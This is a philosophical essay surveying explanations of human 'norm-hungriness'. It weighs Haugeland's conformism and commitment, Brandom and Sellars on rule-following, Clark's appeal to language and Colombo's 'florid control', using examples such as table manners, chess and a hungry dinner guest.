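In a 1982 paper, Haugeland treated a community's norms as enough to make things what they are. He later rejected this view, according to an editorial note to the paper's reprint in the posthumous collection *Dasein Disclosed* (Haugeland 2013). He came to think that at least some people must also be able to take responsibility for keeping the community's understanding of things accountable to the things themselves.

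The editor of that volume, the philosopher of science Joseph Rouse, accepts much of this, including that a practice can go wrong even when everyone in it agrees. But he disagrees with Haugeland about what a practice is. For Haugeland, a social practice consists of people who behave alike, so it takes a committed person to make them answer to objects. Rouse thinks a practice is united by its participants holding one another's performances to account in light of what is at stake in it. He counts the materials and surroundings as part of the practice too. On his view, people answer to what is at issue in the practice, which can change as it goes on, rather than to an object outside it.

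On this view, gathering food in the mushroom village already involves mushrooms and stomach aches as well as villagers, and the stakes are whether people get fed or poisoned. A villager who suspects the mushroom is therefore appealing to something her neighbours care about too, and she can do so from within the practice. This seems to describe most real communities better than Haugeland's conformists do, though he meant them as a simplification. But it does less to explain why she speaks up when everyone would prefer her not to, which is what Haugeland wanted commitment to explain.

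*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* makes the opposite objection, that Haugeland didn't make practices answerable enough. The paper argues that because he gave his two types of skill unequal standing, his account of how we relate to the world remains "quasi-conventionalist", and that a more holistic version could provide a more robust objectivity. Chess illustrates the worry. Players who abandon a hopeless board conclude that it isn't a chess game rather than that the rules of chess are false, but physicists who abandoned Newton's theory concluded that it was false, and not merely that it didn't apply to the solar system. Haugeland can say that scientists also revise their standards, as they did in 1915, but the chess example does little to explain what makes the new standards better than the old.

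### Two layers of norm-hungriness

Haugeland's later work shows that norm-hungriness has two layers: taking up a group's norms and binding oneself to a standard.

Readiness to take up norms leads people to adapt when their group changes, but commitment to a standard can keep them from adapting. Someone who marries into a family that lays the fork on the right will probably start laying it there too, and it would be strange to refuse. A chess player who joins a club where bishops may stand on any square has no such reason to adapt. She can learn the club's game if she likes, but she will still think that it isn't chess.

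The layers probably also differ in how common they are. Haugeland expected nearly everyone to keep nearly all of a community's norms, but he required authentic responsibility only of some people some of the time. A trait that nearly every child shows may well have different causes from one that a few adults show in a crisis.

Conformism and responsibility are probably not wholly separate. Students learn to write down awkward readings partly because supervisors scold them for omitting any, so conformism can instil at least the habits of ordinary responsibility. It is harder to see how it could instil authentic responsibility, because in a crisis the profession is divided over what to keep, and there may be no settled practice to conform to.

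So an explanation of one layer may not explain the other. Imitation and censure might explain where people put their forks without helping to explain why anyone gave up Newton's theory. A capacity to hold on to a difficult goal might explain the patience of the astronomers who searched for Vulcan, but not why a child copies her parents' way of laying a table. Some cases involve both layers. Children who make up a rule about cracks in the pavement are creating both a group norm and a standard for a game, and a child who keeps to the rule after the others have gone home may be doing more than going along.

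Haugeland thought that the first layer came before language and made it possible. He was less definite about language's role in the second. He told Pagondiotis that language is crucial to distinctively human intelligence, but that it doesn't follow that language is sufficient for it, or even possible without other human capacities, such as making maps, building machines and maintaining social practices. He thought that language and these capacities could not be what they are without each other.

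That is compatible with norms coming before language if only simple norms came first and intricate ones, such as the rules of castling, developed alongside it. Commitment would then presumably belong with the intricate ones. A player needs a trained eye, and perhaps nothing more, to notice that a bishop is on the wrong colour, but it is hard to imagine physicists deciding to give up a law that none of them could state. Haugeland didn't settle whether a creature without language could be committed to any standard.

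## The explanation from language

Clark traced norm-hungriness as a whole to language. A physicist who gives up a law presumably does need words to state it, but nobody seems to need words to lay a fork on the left. Clark could still be right for several reasons, three of which are easy to confuse.

The boldest claim is that language constitutes norms. On this view, people who can't give reasons for what they do and ask others for theirs may behave in ways that fit a rule, but they aren't following it. A more modest claim is that language transmits norms, because words let people state, teach and dispute rules about things that are absent or invented. Language may also help people think about norms. By using labels and talking to themselves, they can keep a rule in mind and apply it to their own conduct.

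Someone could accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, they could think that children learn most rules by hearing them stated, but deny that a rule needs words to exist. Similarly, many people learn to cook from books, though cooking doesn't consist of reading.

### Fitting a rule and following one

A shopping trolley with a bad wheel and a cyclist in Britain both keep to the left, but only the cyclist can say why she does so and work out from the same rule which way to go round a roundabout. Sellars and Robert Brandom, Haugeland's colleague at Pittsburgh, think abilities like these separate someone who understands a rule from something that merely fits it.

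Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. In *Action, Norms and Practical Reasoning*, he explains that a speech act matters because it changes which commitments and entitlements people attribute to one another and acknowledge. If Ana says that a vase is red, she is committed to its having a colour, and she is no longer entitled to call it blue. Her listeners keep track of this and can challenge her if she contradicts herself. A parrot may squawk "red" at red things, but nobody can hold it to what follows from calling something red.

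### The regress of rules

People can use words wrongly, so words seem to have rules too. If following a rule requires language, a child would already have to speak to follow the rules by which she learns to speak.

The problem also arises for adults, as Ludwig Wittgenstein showed in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Suppose a parent tells a child that forks go on the left. The child, standing across the table from the diner, lays one on her own left, so the parent adds that "left" means the diner's left. But the child could misunderstand that too. If she needed another rule to interpret each rule, she would never lay the fork.

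Ten forks on the left fit many rules besides "left", so it isn't enough to say that she has to do what people do. The forks fit "left on weekdays" if nobody has watched her on a Sunday, and "the side nearer the window" if the window was on that side. Brandom calls this the gerrymandering objection. He doesn't think it helps to appeal to what people are disposed to do next, because whatever they were disposed to do would then be right and they could never make a mistake.

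Sellars tried to stop the regress by distinguishing rules about what someone ought to do from rules about what ought to be. A person has to understand a rule of the first kind to obey it, but something can conform to a rule of the second kind without understanding it. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, gives the example of feeling sorrow for someone bereaved, which is correct even though nobody can feel it by deciding to.

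A toddler who says "red" on seeing a tomato is in a similar position. She is speaking as she ought to, but only her parents are obeying a rule. They think children ought to call red things red, and conclude that they ought to encourage her when she does and correct her when she doesn't. At first she only makes noises that sound like words. To be speaking, she has to respond to what she sees with suitable words, move from one sentence to another in patterns of valid inference, and tend to raise her hand after saying that she will. She also has to avoid certain combinations, such as saying that it is raining and not raining. Sellars thought habits of avoidance mattered most. Later she learns to talk about talk, which lets her correct other people and herself, and she becomes, in Sellars's words, "one who trains himself".

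This explains how a child gets started, but not how the species did, because the parents already understand the rules and were trained by their own parents. Sellars mentions that natural selection can also produce patterned behaviour, such as the dances of bees. Selection needs no trainer, but it doesn't seem to produce norms, since a bee whose dance misleads the hive has only malfunctioned and hasn't violated a norm.

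Haugeland's conformists could have trained the first speakers, since they correct one another without understanding the rules they uphold. Sellars also thought that a child gropes toward all of language at once, rather than learning to talk about things first and about words later. If the species did the same, half-formed talk and half-formed correction could have improved together, without a first trainer who knew the rules.

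### Brandom's community without language

Brandom's answer is closer to Haugeland's. Hattiangadi notes in *Making it Implicit* (2003) that Brandom built on the thought experiment in Haugeland's 1982 paper. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom imagined a community that has norms but no concepts yet, and explained its norms in three steps.

1. An act is incorrect because members of the community take it to be incorrect.
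2. They take it to be incorrect in practice, through how they treat the person who did it.
3. To begin with, treating someone in this way consists in being disposed to punish them, perhaps by beating them with sticks or keeping them out of a gathering.

Nobody in this community has to state or interpret a rule, so the regress never starts. Once the norms about what people may say and what follows from it become intricate enough, the members are speaking a language.

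Hattiangadi argues that Brandom avoids the regress but faces the gerrymandering objection again. For example, John points at something and says "that's red", and Emma becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances but not in others. When she later punishes him, it might be for calling an orange thing red, for pointing, or for talking at dusk, and her past punishments fit many such rules. Emma can't settle which rule she is enforcing by thinking about what he did wrong, because she has no concepts yet. And if whatever she is disposed to punish counts as wrong, she can't punish him by mistake.

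Brandom can reply that some punishments consist in changing what a person may do. For example, a smoker who takes too many puffs might lose the right to go first next time. But he has lost that right only if the others would object to his going first anyway, so the reply still depends on what they are disposed to punish. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, defends Brandom with a better understanding of sanctions and an expressivist reading. Roughly, Brandom's expressivism is the view that words such as "ought" let people say what they were already doing when they corrected one another. By contrast, *Brandom on the sources of normativity* counts the first chapter among the most unsatisfactory sections of Brandom's book.

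How much the objection matters depends on what Brandom is trying to explain. For a theory of meaning, he needs the community's practice to settle that "green" means green, and not "green until tomorrow and blue afterwards". Dispositions to punish probably can't do that. But he needs much less to explain how norms began. A village where nobody has eaten outdoors can have a norm for where forks go on the table without having a settled view about where they go at a picnic. Most norms don't settle cases that haven't come up, which is one reason people argue about what they require.

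So Brandom's answer probably works as an account of how rough norms could begin. But it puts norms before language, so he can't also hold that all norms depend on language. He can still hold the narrower claim that language constitutes the norms of reasoning and makes it possible to act on an understanding of a rule. On whether people could have had norms before they could talk, Brandom in effect agrees with Haugeland and disagrees with Clark.

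### Norms in unspoken skill

Most English speakers say "a big red ball" and think "a red big ball" sounds wrong, though few could state the rule it breaks. So language itself depends on norms that most of its speakers have never put into words.

Sellars made a similar point about reasoning. Jones thinks that all men are mortal and infers that no non-mortals are men. Smith thinks that he is entitled to say that all men are mortal, infers that he is entitled to say that no non-mortals are men, and says it. They arrive at the same sentence, but only Jones has inferred it from the premise that all men are mortal. Smith has reasoned about what he is allowed to say. If every inference had to go the way Smith's did, each would require a further inference about what one is allowed to say, and so on without end.

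Dreyfus went further and argued that much of what people do well involves no concepts. One of his examples was that people in conversation stand at the customary distance from each other without knowing what it is. When someone comes too close, they feel a tension that goes away when they step back. Dreyfus called on other philosophers to show how conceptual abilities grow out of skills like this, but did not do so himself.

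Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, thinks that Dreyfus was held back by an assumption he shared with Sellars and Brandom, that to have a concept is to have mastered the use of a word. Without that assumption, an animal could have concepts if it could recombine its representations systematically enough to solve new problems, an idea Temple takes from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. Temple adds Haugeland's account of objectivity to explain what is distinctive about human reason. The resulting sequence runs from representation through concepts to metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, without requiring a sudden leap into language at any step.

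In *Intentionality in Action*, Cash (2000) offers an evolutionary explanation of how norms could begin in tacit practice. On this account, norms lasted because they helped the groups that had them survive and prosper. This explains why norms exist, but Cash acknowledges that it doesn't justify any of them.

But unspoken skill isn't enough to make a norm. A climber who misjudges a hold feels it at once, yet she has done nothing wrong. The tension of standing too close to someone might also be only discomfort, so Dreyfus's view needs something like the censure in Haugeland's account.

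A more serious difficulty is that all these examples involve people who can talk. John McDowell, another Pittsburgh philosopher, argued against Dreyfus that concepts are involved even in the unreflective skill of rational adults. If he is right, the example of the woman who steps back from a stranger shows that people can keep a norm without stating it, but not that a creature without language could keep one.

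### Telling people the rules

The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a mother dog that needs to keep her puppies from eating poisonous orange toads. She can't tell them about the toads, so she has to wait for one to appear and bark when the puppies approach it. Even then, they might learn to avoid only that toad, or anything orange, or anything that hops. A human parent can say "never eat orange toads" in a couple of seconds, with no toad in sight.

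The difference grows with the number of rules. A community's food taboos might all forbid a certain kind of relative to eat a certain food on a certain occasion. With words for ten kinds of relative, ten foods and ten occasions, its members could state a thousand taboos. To teach by frowning that uncles may not eat eels at weddings, they would need an uncle to eat eels at a wedding. The uncle would then have to work out whether he had offended by eating eels at all, by eating them at a wedding, or by eating before the bride did.

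Words also let people make rules about things that don't exist. Children can agree that the cracks in the pavement are full of crocodiles, then argue about whether a baby in a pushchair has been eaten. Words also make it much easier to teach castling, which would be very hard to learn from disapproving looks.

Haugeland could accept all this. It explains how norms become numerous and intricate, but it doesn't imply that they began with language.

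### Talking to oneself

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934) thought that children learn to use other people's words to govern themselves. A parent tells a child not to touch the lamp. The child starts saying "don't touch" aloud to herself as she reaches for it, and later she says it silently. Vygotsky tested the idea by making children's activities go wrong, for instance by making sure that a child who was drawing didn't have the pencil he needed. The children then talked to themselves much more. He concluded that they used such talk to work out what to do, whereas the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had thought it merely accompanied what they were doing.

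Vygotsky also discussed two sisters, aged five and seven, who decided to play at being sisters. They ordinarily behaved as sisters without thinking about it, but once they had named the role, they had a standard to live up to, and they made a point of dressing and talking alike.

Clark gives a similar account of what language does for thought. People can hear a word, repeat it and compare it with other words, so someone who has a word for a pattern can pay attention to the pattern itself and to her own thoughts about it. Of the three claims about language, this one probably fits best with Clark's remark that norm-hungriness is a secondary effect.

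Dennett called the most deliberate use of symbols "florid representing". Lions sometimes seem to hunt as a team, with one distracting the herd while others circle round. Dennett imagined a lion that first laid out twigs to represent the herd and stones to represent the hunters, checked that the others were watching, and moved the stones to show them the plan. No lion does this, but children do something like it when they plan a play in a football huddle. This is florid representing because the children know they are using one thing to stand for another. Dennett suspected that people learn to do this in public, with words and tokens, before they can do it in their heads. Florid control, the capacity Colombo emphasizes, concerns self-control rather than symbols.

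A person who can represent a rule in this way can apply it to herself. A woman eating alone may notice the fork on the right, think "wrong side" and move it. She can also ask whether the rule is a good one, as physicists had to ask about Newton's laws. So self-directed speech may matter more for committing to a standard than for picking up a group's habits.

### What each claim predicts

Each claim has different implications for creatures that never had language and for people who lose it. All of them concern language rather than speech, so a deaf child who signs has the language they require.

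| Claim | Creatures that never had language | People who lose language |
|---|---|---|
| Language constitutes norms | They have no norms, however much they copy and punish one another | They stop following rules to the extent that they can no longer reason with others |
| Language transmits norms | They may have norms, but only a few, about things they actually encounter | They keep the norms they know, but struggle to learn new ones that nobody can demonstrate |
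| Language equips the mind | They keep norms by habit or when others might object, and do badly in unfamiliar cases | They keep well-practised norms, but struggle to hold an unfamiliar rule in mind |

The predictions in the top row are the hardest to test. Someone with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, may be unable to give any reasons. But if she still keeps the rules of chess, Sellars could say that she is reasoning inwardly. His simplified model equates having a thought with saying it or being briefly disposed to say it, and he allowed that something might block the disposition. He also called the model radically oversimplified and accepted inner episodes that are verbal only by analogy.

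That may well be true of her. But if every silent rule-follower is said to have language inside, and every chimpanzee that punishes is said to show only a regularity, no evidence could count against the claim. To make it testable, its defenders have to specify beforehand what a creature without language would have to do to qualify as following a rule.

The other claims are easier to test because they predict differences of degree. The effects of losing language would also depend on what a person has lost. Someone who can't speak aloud but still has inner speech should find it easier to hold on to a new rule than someone who has lost both.

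### Ability and appetite

Even if language makes all these things possible, that doesn't explain why people take up so many rules, including useless ones, just as being able to play chess doesn't make anyone want to play it.

Asking for reasons might create some demand for rules. A child asks why the fork goes on the left, and her father, who has never thought about it, says "because that's where it goes". His habit becomes a rule for her. Conversations like this could produce many norms, but only among people willing to accept such an answer, and that willingness is a large part of norm-hungriness.

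Language might explain some of the apparent appetite for norms, because it makes rules easy to pass on. If a rule takes only a few seconds to state, people with a slight readiness to adopt rules could still end up with thousands of them. But rules that are quick to state are also easy to ignore, so an abundant supply doesn't explain why people keep so many of them.

Dennett told a story about his son that shows the difference between ability and appetite. When the boy was about five, Dennett told him there was a dead skunk in the road and said "I one it". The boy had to answer "I two it", and they went on counting until one of them had to say "I eight it". The boy was delighted and wanted to play for hours. To get the joke, he had to notice that words are sounds that people can combine according to a rule. It is hard to see how he could have done that without language, but language doesn't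 explain why he wanted to keep playing.

Cash's account of how people come to describe themselves leaves the same gap. When someone accepts that she has a goal, she takes on an obligation to act accordingly. Cash attributes this to the ability to describe oneself as others would, together with a disposition to live up to the description. Language could supply the ability, but people also need the disposition.

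Learning a language may require some of the appetite for norms that Clark hoped to explain. An English child has no reason to say "dog" rather than "chien" except that the people around her do. She learns thousands of words this way, and soon she corrects people who get them wrong. Clark could reply that she first says "juice" because it gets her juice, and only later comes to think of it as the right word. On that view, her first words would follow instrumental rules, like the rule of salting the water for pasta, rather than norms.

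If Clark is right, children should at first use words without minding whether other people use them correctly, and should take up other arbitrary rules only once they have some command of language. Haugeland's account implies instead that children should show some readiness to adopt and enforce arbitrary ways of doing things before they can say much.

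## The explanation from florid control

Clark and Colombo disagree about why dogs don't keep a norm of chastity. Clark thinks that language makes patterns such as chastity available to a mind, so a dog can't consider the idea. Colombo thinks that some animals might grasp the idea but couldn't value chastity or stick to it against their other drives, because they lack what he calls florid control.

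### What florid control is

Colombo defines florid control as a combination of two capacities. The first is to value thoughts and behaviours that are biologically arbitrary, meaning that they don't obviously help anyone stay alive or reproduce. The second is to keep pursuing them despite distractions, strong emotions and competing desires. His examples are chastity and hunger strikes. He doesn't credit anyone with the phrase. Dennett also uses the word "florid", in "florid representing", but that is weak evidence that Colombo borrowed it from him.

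Many animals control themselves in less florid ways. A cat crouches motionless until a bird hops closer, and a low-ranking wolf leaves a carcass alone while the others eat. In experiments, apes pass up a small treat to get a larger one. In each case the restraint gets the animal food or keeps it safe.

A dog that balances a biscuit on its nose until its owner lets it eat is harder to classify, because the behaviour is as arbitrary as a rule of etiquette. But the dog does it for the biscuit or its owner's approval, so its goal isn't arbitrary. The same doubt applies to one of Colombo's examples, a prisoner on hunger strike. The prisoner usually wants something, such as release, and may want it for ordinary biological reasons. Someone who fasts only because she thinks it is right is a clearer case of florid control.

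Florid control is supposed to explain norm-hungriness. If people can value almost anything for its own sake, and hold to it when they are hungry, frightened or bored, then they can take up a norm whatever it requires, while other animals can take up only the patterns that bring a reward.

Colombo links each capacity to a part of the brain. He suggests that valuing depends mainly on the dopamine system, which helps animals learn what is worth pursuing. In humans, it would let an idea acquire the kind of value that food and water have from the start. The neuroscientist Read Montague calls this ability a "superpower". Sticking to a goal depends on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which is unusually large and complex in humans.

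This would supply the brain change that Haugeland left unspecified. But the evidence is indirect. Monkeys have both systems too, and differences in size or wiring don't show that human brains use them for arbitrary goals in particular.

### A hungry guest

Tom is a guest at a dinner where nobody eats until the host begins. He is hungry and has hot food on his plate, but the host is still in the kitchen.

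The sight and smell of the food give Tom an impulse to pick up his fork. To resist it, he has to keep in mind that he is waiting, which takes more than knowing the rule. *Cognitive Control*, an introduction to the subject on the Brains Blog, describes patients who could state the rules of a task while breaking them. A guest in their condition might start eating even though he could explain that everyone should wait for the host. The patients could still do complicated, familiar tasks, but they couldn't control when they did them. One got ready for bed in someone else's bedroom. Another, a former nurse, started using a blood pressure apparatus at the mere sight of an outstretched arm.

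Tom can't both eat and wait, so his brain must also register that the impulse and the goal conflict. Many neuroscientists think that the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the brain, helps to detect such conflicts. *Neural dynamics of cognitive control* (Lydon-Staley, Mucha and colleagues, 2025) describes cognitive control as helping people pursue goals despite resistance or uncertainty about what to do. Besides being hungry, Tom may be uncertain, for example about whether the rule covers the bread.

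He then overrides the impulse. He puts down the fork, looks away from his plate and asks his neighbour about her journey.

After enough dinners, Tom no longer reaches for his fork, because waiting has become a habit. Colombo describes two models of how instructions affect learning from rewards, and they suggest different accounts of this change. In an "override" model, the brain keeps learning from experience which actions bring rewards, and the instruction overrides that learning only at the moment of choice. Eating early would therefore stay just as attractive, and Tom would have to resist it at every dinner. In a "bias" model, the instruction changes the learning itself, so waiting could gradually become more attractive than eating early. The bias model makes it easier to see how manners become second nature, though researchers developed both models to explain much simpler choices.

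Whether Tom's control is florid depends on why he waits. If he waits because he wants another invitation, he is restraining himself for the sake of future meals, much as the cat does. His control is florid if he waits because he thinks that one ought to, and would do so even if the others had gone to help in the kitchen. The hypothesis is difficult to test because his behavior at the table looks the same in both cases, and keeping a norm usually brings approval as well.

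### Many small acts of restraint

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, argues in *The Atoms of Self-Control* (2021) that self-control is a skilled sequence of many small actions, rather than the single override that the description of Tom suggests. On his account, a craving produces a stream of brief "response pulses". For Tom, these might be a glance at the potatoes, a thought about how they would taste, and the start of a movement towards the fork. He can respond to each with an equally brief mental action, such as looking away or dropping the thought.

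A calculation with invented numbers shows why the sequence matters. Suppose the host is away for three minutes and Tom feels an impulse every ten seconds, making 18 in all. If he has the same independent chance *p* of overriding each of *n* impulses, he waits until the end with probability *p*ⁿ. With a 95% chance each time, this is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, so Tom would still start early at most dinners.

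| Tom's situation | Impulses | Chance of overriding each | Chance of waiting until the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| He watches his plate | 18 | 95% | 40% |
| He looks away, which halves the impulses | 9 | 95% | 63% |
| He watches his plate but has had more practice | 18 | 99% | 83% |
| He looks away and has had more practice | 9 | 99% | 91% |
| He watches his plate and the host takes six minutes | 36 | 95% | 16% |

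The impulses probably aren't independent, since resisting might tire Tom, or the food might go cold and tempt him less. But the calculation suggests that people can keep a demanding norm without unusual strength of will if they learn to avoid temptation, for example by looking away from the plate.

The chance of overriding an impulse also depends on how much Tom cares about waiting. Suppose each impulse is equally likely to have any strength from 0 to 10, and Tom overrides any impulse weaker than the effort he is prepared to make. An effort of 9.5 gives him the 95% chance in the first row. At home alone, he has the same capacity for self-control but sees no reason to make any effort, so he eats at once.

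### How such control could have evolved

Our ancestors presumably acquired self-control for reasons other than good manners. In *Toolmaking and the Evolution of Normative Cognition* (2021), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes that norms began as standards of technique. Someone shaping a stone handaxe has to strike it at the right place and angle, and a single bad blow can ruin it. To learn this, she needs some sense of how a blow ought to go, so she can tell when hers has gone wrong. Birch thinks that core parts of our capacity for norms evolved because they helped people pass on skills like this one. People later extended the capacity to fairness, ritual and kinship.

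The proposal fits the hypothesis about florid control. A learner may have to repeat the same movement hundreds of times, and this practice produces no food. It would help if she cared about getting the blow right for its own sake and kept practising when she was bored or her hands hurt.

But a good handaxe is useful, so a rule about where to strike looks like an instrumental rule. A learner might also pick up a useless rule, because she often can't tell which of her teacher's movements matter. If he turns the stone over before each blow, she does best to copy that too, and not turning it may soon feel wrong to her. For this to become a social norm, other people would also have to mind when she forgets.

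Birch's proposal seems to fit the second layer of norm-hungriness, commitment to a standard, better than the first. A toolmaker can see from a shattered handaxe that she was wrong, even if everyone around her approved of the blow, but someone who lays the fork on the right gets no such evidence of a mistake.

Ivan Gonzalez-Cabrera's *A Lineage Explanation of Human Normative Guidance* (*Synthese*, 2022) gives a different account. A lineage explanation tries to show how a trait could have developed through a series of small changes. This one begins with goal-directed control, which is choosing an action for its expected effects rather than repeating what has worked before. Great apes already have it. An ape that wants termites can find that a stick is too thick for the hole, and Gonzalez-Cabrera counts the mental states that guide such choices as normative in an instrumental sense. He argues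 that this kind of reasoning evolved together with shared intentionality, the ability to pursue a goal jointly, and that the combination enabled people to represent social norms.

Two people carrying a log illustrate how this might work. If one lets go early, she spoils something both were doing, and the other has grounds to complain.

On this account, self-control matters less than Colombo thinks. Apes already have it, and the important change is that humans use it for shared goals. Since carrying logs is useful, nobody needs to value anything biologically arbitrary at the start. That makes the first step easier to believe, but leaves it unclear how people who could carry logs together came to have rules about forks.

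### Norms that train self-control

Norms might also produce self-control. In *Moral Disciplining* (2023), Léo Fitouchi, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard ask why so many societies condemn gluttony, lust, drinking and even some kinds of music and dance, which often seem to harm nobody. They argue that cooperation requires people to resist temptations, such as taking more than their share. People think that indulgence weakens the ability to resist, and that fasting, sobriety and regular worship strengthen it. So people condemn gluttony partly because they expect it to make the glutton less cooperative.

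If this is right, chastity may be less arbitrary than it looks. In a community that trusts people who practise it, chastity could bring allies, help and eventually perhaps a good marriage. Colombo could reply that a chaste person needn't aim at any of this. That seems fair, since florid control concerns what people value rather than what their behaviour achieves. But if people can benefit from chastity without aiming to, natural selection could have favoured those who valued things like chastity, even if they had no general power to value useless things.

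The more serious difficulty is that norms may have come before self-control. Perhaps humans took up norms for some other reason and became good at controlling themselves because their norms required it, just as a child gets practice at waiting when her parents make her wait at every meal.

It is uncertain how much such practice improves self-control. Experiments in which adults practise small acts of restraint for a few weeks have found modest gains at best. Fitouchi and his colleagues can explain why people condemn gluttony even if practice has no effect, because their explanation requires only that people believe it works. The claim that norms produced human self-control requires practice to work. The experiments don't rule this out, though, because they tested a few weeks of practice in adults rather than years of it in childhood.

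Someone needs some self-control to begin the training, as defenders of florid control can point out, but the first norms may have needed no more than a cat or a wolf has. A group could have started with easy norms, become better at restraint by keeping them, and then moved on to harder ones. Florid control would then be partly a result of norm-hungriness, and it couldn't fully explain how norm-hungriness began.

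### The appetite for norms

Florid control, like language, might seem to explain how people can keep norms but not why they want them, since being able to resist a potato doesn't give anyone a reason to resist it.

Colombo answers this better than Clark does, because he makes valuing part of florid control. Someone with florid control can wait, and can also come to care about waiting. But then the explanation depends mostly on valuing, and saying that people keep useless norms because they can value useless things comes close to restating what needs explaining.

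The capacity to value arbitrary things also has many uses besides norms. A man might go without meals and sleep to spend his life counting the pebbles on a beach. He would have as much florid control as anyone, yet he might have bad table manners. So florid control would explain why people take up arbitrary projects, but not why so many of those projects consist of following other people's rules.

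A result that Colombo reports about hotel towels suggests that something else is involved. Bathroom cards asking guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment are often ineffective. When researchers told guests that most guests reused their towels, reuse increased significantly. There is no reason to think that the guests who read the two messages differed in self-control or command of language. They seem to have responded to what other people did, as Haugeland's conformists would.

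Florid control explains censoriousness even less well. It concerns a person's own conduct, so it can help to explain why Tom waits, but not why he minds when the man opposite starts eating. If anything, Tom needs self-control to keep quiet about it. Fitouchi and his colleagues could say that Tom sees a lack of restraint at dinner as a sign that the man will be unreliable elsewhere. That may explain some people's disapproval of greed, but not their disapproval of how others use their forks.

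Colombo tries to say more about motivation by appealing to caring, in response to the economist Robert Sugden, who explains norm-keeping by resentment. On Sugden's view, people naturally resent those who frustrate their expectations, and they dislike being resented. Tom waits because the others expect him to and would resent him if he didn't. Colombo objects that their resentment would move Tom only if he already cared what they felt. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had likewise argued that emotional sanctions can only supplement a more basic motive for complying.

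However, the appeal to caring may undermine the appeal to florid control. Social animals benefit greatly from caring what their companions feel. If Tom waits because he cares about the people at the table, his goal isn't biologically arbitrary, and ordinary self-control is enough to explain what he does.

Colombo's explanation therefore also requires people to care about norms for their own sake, and he cites experiments with economic games as evidence that they do. Many participants repay gifts from strangers and punish people who break certain norms, even when the game is anonymous and played only once, and doing so costs them money. Other experiments count against this, since participants tend to be more selfish when the other players can't detect what they chose. But a significant share still behave generously.

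These results are good evidence that fear of other people's resentment isn't the only motive. They are weaker evidence for florid control, because the norms concern fairness and gifts, and people could keep those out of sympathy or a sense of justice. A stronger test would be whether people accept a loss, in private, to keep a rule as pointless as the one about forks.

### Norms that take no effort

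Following most norms is much easier than going on a hunger strike. People stand at the customary distance, say "thank you" and lay the fork on the left without any struggle, so self-control seems an odd explanation for their conduct.

Colombo replies that florid control needn't be conscious. He quotes Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland, who argue that someone with a firm goal often ignores distractions and suppresses disruptive drives without being aware of it. When manners have become second nature, people don't have to work out what to do.

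This describes Tom well after a hundred dinners, because he presumably still gets hungry and no longer notices himself ignoring his hunger, but it describes someone laying a table poorly. A child who learns where the fork goes has no urge to put it on the right, so there is nothing to suppress, consciously or otherwise. If every habit counted as unconscious control, we could never find a norm that people followed without it, and the hypothesis would explain nothing.

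The patients who lacked cognitive control suggest a more precise way to divide the work. They kept their routines but couldn't fit them to the occasion. Such a patient might lay a table perfectly well, but in a stranger's house in the middle of the afternoon. So control may play a part even in norms that require no sacrifice, because people have to keep track of which norm applies where. But any complicated activity requires this kind of control, including preparing a meal for oneself.

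The hypothesis therefore seems most plausible for norms that are hard to keep, such as those requiring fasting, chastity or letting others into the lifeboats first. These norms are important, and other animals may well be unable to keep them. But only a small part of what people do because they think it is the done thing involves norms like these.

### Whether arbitrary goals need words

Clark could grant that chastity requires extraordinary self-control and still insist that language comes first. Holding a goal in mind requires some way to represent it, and an arbitrary goal may be hard to represent without words. No bodily feeling prompts people to observe Lent, for example, in the way that hunger prompts an animal to look for food.

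Clark's main evidence, according to Colombo, was an experiment by Roger Thompson and colleagues in which some chimpanzees learned to associate one plastic token with pairs of identical objects, such as two cups, and another with pairs of different objects, such as a cup and a shoe. Unlike untrained chimps, they could then solve a more abstract problem, recognizing that a pair of cups and a pair of shoes were alike because each contained two of the same thing. Clark thought the trained chimps only had to call to mind the token for each pair and check whether the tokens matched. He thought that words such as "duty" and "promise" help people in the same way.

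Colombo replies that macaques fail at problems like the chimps' but know a lot about their own society. In one study, macaques trained with photographs of a single mother and her offspring could then pick out other mothers and offspring from their group. In another, macaques watched videos of unfamiliar monkeys in conflict and learned to recognize which was dominant. Colombo concludes that an animal can navigate a complex social world without recoding what it sees into anything like tokens. He doesn't find it wildly implausible that some animals could have the concept of chastity, since chastity is a salient kind of behaviour.

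The studies support the first conclusion better than the second. Macaques can see mothers and infants, and they have good reason to care who is dominant. But chastity is a pattern of not mating. A monkey that hasn't mated all month may be chaste or may have failed to find a mate, and the difference is whether it intends to keep abstaining. Although sex is salient to monkeys, indefinite abstinence probably isn't.

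Some arbitrary goals are less abstract. Tom is waiting for something he will be able to see, and the dog with the biscuit on its nose suggests that an animal can wait for an arbitrary signal without having a sentence in its head. A fast that ends at sunset might be similar, but a forty-day fast requires someone to keep count, which is much harder without words or marks.

Words also let people take up a goal instantly. The John Templeton Foundation's *Toward a scientific understanding of the human capacity for cognitive control* gives the example of obeying advice not to scratch an itch, which it calls uniquely human, partly because people can do it without training. The example is meant to illustrate self-control, but it illustrates language just as well, since understanding the advice is what lets a person obey it immediately.

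Language is also hard to separate from control. Cohen (2017), in *Cognitive Control*, calls cognitive control perhaps the most distinguishing characteristic of human behaviour, and includes language processing among the many activities that engage it. If speaking and understanding require control, some improvement in control may have had to come before language. That would support Colombo's order of events, but the control needed to follow a sentence isn't florid control.

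Colombo concedes that norm-hungriness would depend on language if it meant a readiness to accept norms in the philosopher Allan Gibbard's sense. For Gibbard, accepting a norm is a tendency both to act on it and to avow it in discussion, including discussion of situations that aren't present. Colombo also thinks that churches, schools and legal systems require language, because people in them make norms about other norms. A vow of lifelong chastity usually involves both avowal and an institution of this kind. So chastity, which Colombo uses to show that dogs lack florid control, is one of the norms that people would find hardest to adopt without words.

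## Explanations that need neither as the single basis

Four-year-old Nadia takes her shoes off at her grandmother's door and objects when her uncle walks in wearing boots. She needs few words and hardly any self-control to do this. Clark's and Colombo's explanations work best for norms that are intricate or hard to keep, so they leave much of Nadia's behavior unexplained. Three other accounts give language and self-control smaller roles. The first explains norms with an evolved system for them, the second with general learning helped by culture, and the third with different mechanisms for different norms.

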